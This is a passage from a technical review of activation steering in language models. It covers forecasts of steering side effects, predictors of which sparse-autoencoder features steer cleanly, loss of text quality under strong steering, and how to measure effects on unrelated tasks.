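The team's own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, and W is a matrix that predicts what a change in the stream becomes four to five layers later. The vector rⱼ is a probe, a set of weights that estimates behaviour j's score from the later activations. The team fitted W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). If W turns v into (0.8, −0.3), the forecast is −0.3, so steering should weaken the behaviour even though v and r are perpendicular.

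The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors whose effects the forecast had not seen.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the most similar vector's measured effects | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
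| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast improves on the cosine but remains far below the limit. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. With all 67 included, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. The probes seem to be the main weakness, because the correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.45 when the team steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations.

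The forecast predicted the right direction for 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction was right for 50 to 58 per cent. The cosine was right for 66 to 75 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the forecast in any of the models.

The forecast was worse at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each vector, only 25 to 34 per cent were among the most strongly affected. Choosing the behaviours that other vectors changed most gave 42 to 54 per cent, but this requires earlier steering experiments on the same model. All these percentages also depend on the judge model. When one author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their rankings agreed well enough to meet the team's standard for only four behaviours.

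### Predicting which features will steer cleanly

An experimenter choosing among several features may want to predict which will have the fewest side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested such predictions for 300 features in each of four models. Each test added a feature's write vector once, at strength 1, to the last token of a text. The feature was highly active on some of the texts and inactive on others.

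Duan's first measure, stability, describes how consistently a feature changes the logits. If Δ is the list of changes to all logits on one text, and Δ̄ is the average of these lists over all texts, then

stability = average of |cos(Δ, Δ̄)|

A signed version of stability leaves out the absolute value, so it falls when a feature's effect reverses on some texts. Suppose a feature changes two logits by (1, 0) on three texts and by (−1, 0) on a fourth. The average change is (0.5, 0), and its cosines with the four changes are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is therefore 0.5, while the absolute version is 1, the maximum.

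The second measure, spread, counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the output:

spread = (average number of later features changed) / (average length of Δ)

If a push changes 12 later features and Δ has length 4, the spread is 3.

Duan then predicted these properties from statistics available before steering. These included crowding (the average overlap between a feature's write vector and those of its nearest neighbours) and footprint (the total size of the logit changes that the logit lens predicts). The table gives the strongest single statistic for each model and the rank correlations from combining many statistics.

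| Model | Strongest single signal | Signed stability, combined | Later features changed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding, for later features changed (0.466) | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | Footprint, for later features changed (0.391) | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the read vector, for stability (0.350) | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Footprint, for later features changed (0.464) | 0.447 | 0.631 |

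No signal was best in every model, so experimenters have to refit the predictor for each model and autoencoder. Some of the correlation with the number of later features changed may also reflect the overall size of a feature's effect, since features that change the output more tend to change everything else more too.

In a stricter test, Duan compared features of similar predicted strength. Duan trained the predictor on some features, used it to pick the cleanest and messiest of the others, and steered both groups (25 to 32 features each) on new texts.

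| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small showed a significant improvement on both measures. Pythia improved significantly only in stability, and Gemma and Llama only in spread. Stability was also low in the two larger models, even for features that the predictor ranked as clean.

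The pushes were very weak by the standards of practical steering. In Llama, Δ had an average length of about 12.8 across a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a typical logit changed by only about 0.04. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in spread already weakened when Duan doubled the strength to 2. The results may therefore not apply to pushes strong enough to change what a model writes.

### Text quality in free-form writing

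Strong steering also damages the writing. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied this in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using difference-in-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment or reading level of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

Output quality fell substantially in all models at strengths above 2. As strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the steering direction. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for reading level, and larger models withstood stronger steering.

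The early stage is easy to overlook because an invented event can be fluent, so an experimenter has to compare the summary with its source to notice it. Tests of knowledge can also miss damage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes earlier work in which steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering visibly degraded open-ended text. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that benchmarks of knowledge and fluency did not predict when steered text would lose coherence.

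Automatic ratings can still help to find a usable range of steering strengths. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human and model ratings of comprehensibility began to fall at about the same strength. A change in answer length is another warning sign. When *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered towards compassion, one method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

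Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones. Combining the two allowed weaker steering. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by a given amount required a steering strength of about 1.5 without a matching prompt, but only 0.5 with one. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best compromise between control and quality at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it damaged quality more than steering alone.

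Another option is to steer only some token positions. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity and repetition in Gemma 2 2B rose with the share of positions steered. Steering fewer positions usually required stronger steering at each one, which offset part of the benefit.

### Testing unrelated behaviour

Side effects can also depend on the prompt. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, raised one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional texting partner more distant. The added vector was 0.3 times as long as the stream. On six ordinary tasks without the character, the average task-completion score fell only slightly, from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5.

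With the character prompt, however, the model sometimes avoided the question "what is 9 times 6", with replies such as "Who cares about math". It answered correctly in one of three trials, compared with three of three without steering and eight of nine with random neurons. Every number it gave was correct, so the push affected whether it answered rather than its arithmetic. Three trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast shows why experimenters should test unrelated tasks under the same prompt as the steered behaviour.

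Steering the chosen neuron raised the average distance rating from about 1.1 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, but steering random neurons also raised it, to between 1.2 and 2.0. Some of the increase might therefore occur with any intervention of that size.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a standard measure for each unrelated test:

side effect = average score without steering − average score with steering

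A positive value means performance got worse. The suite covers language quality, safety and reliability, and tasks such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. It is broader than AxBench, whose strength sweeps do not test unrelated concepts, as Shi and colleagues point out. Averages can hide changes, so it helps to count changed answers as well. If steering corrects ten answers out of 100 and spoils ten others, the average stays the same although 20 answers changed.

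Quality scores also miss changes that are neither better nor worse, such as a more formal tone. To detect these, an experimenter can list behaviours that should stay the same and score them on prompts where they could appear. If the units were selected using a preservation penalty, these prompts should differ from the ones used in that penalty. The number of prompts limits what the test can rule out. If all 100 arithmetic answers remain correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

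A forecast saves work mainly when there are many candidate vectors. Measuring one vector as Ong and colleagues did takes 96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 answers, about as many as they needed to build the forecast for a whole model. With hundreds of candidates, a forecast can help researchers choose which vectors to test first and which behaviours to check first, but it can't show that the remaining behaviours are safe. In the three models, only 18 to 23 per cent of the side effects that turned out to be largest were in the tenth that Ong and colleagues had forecast to be largest.
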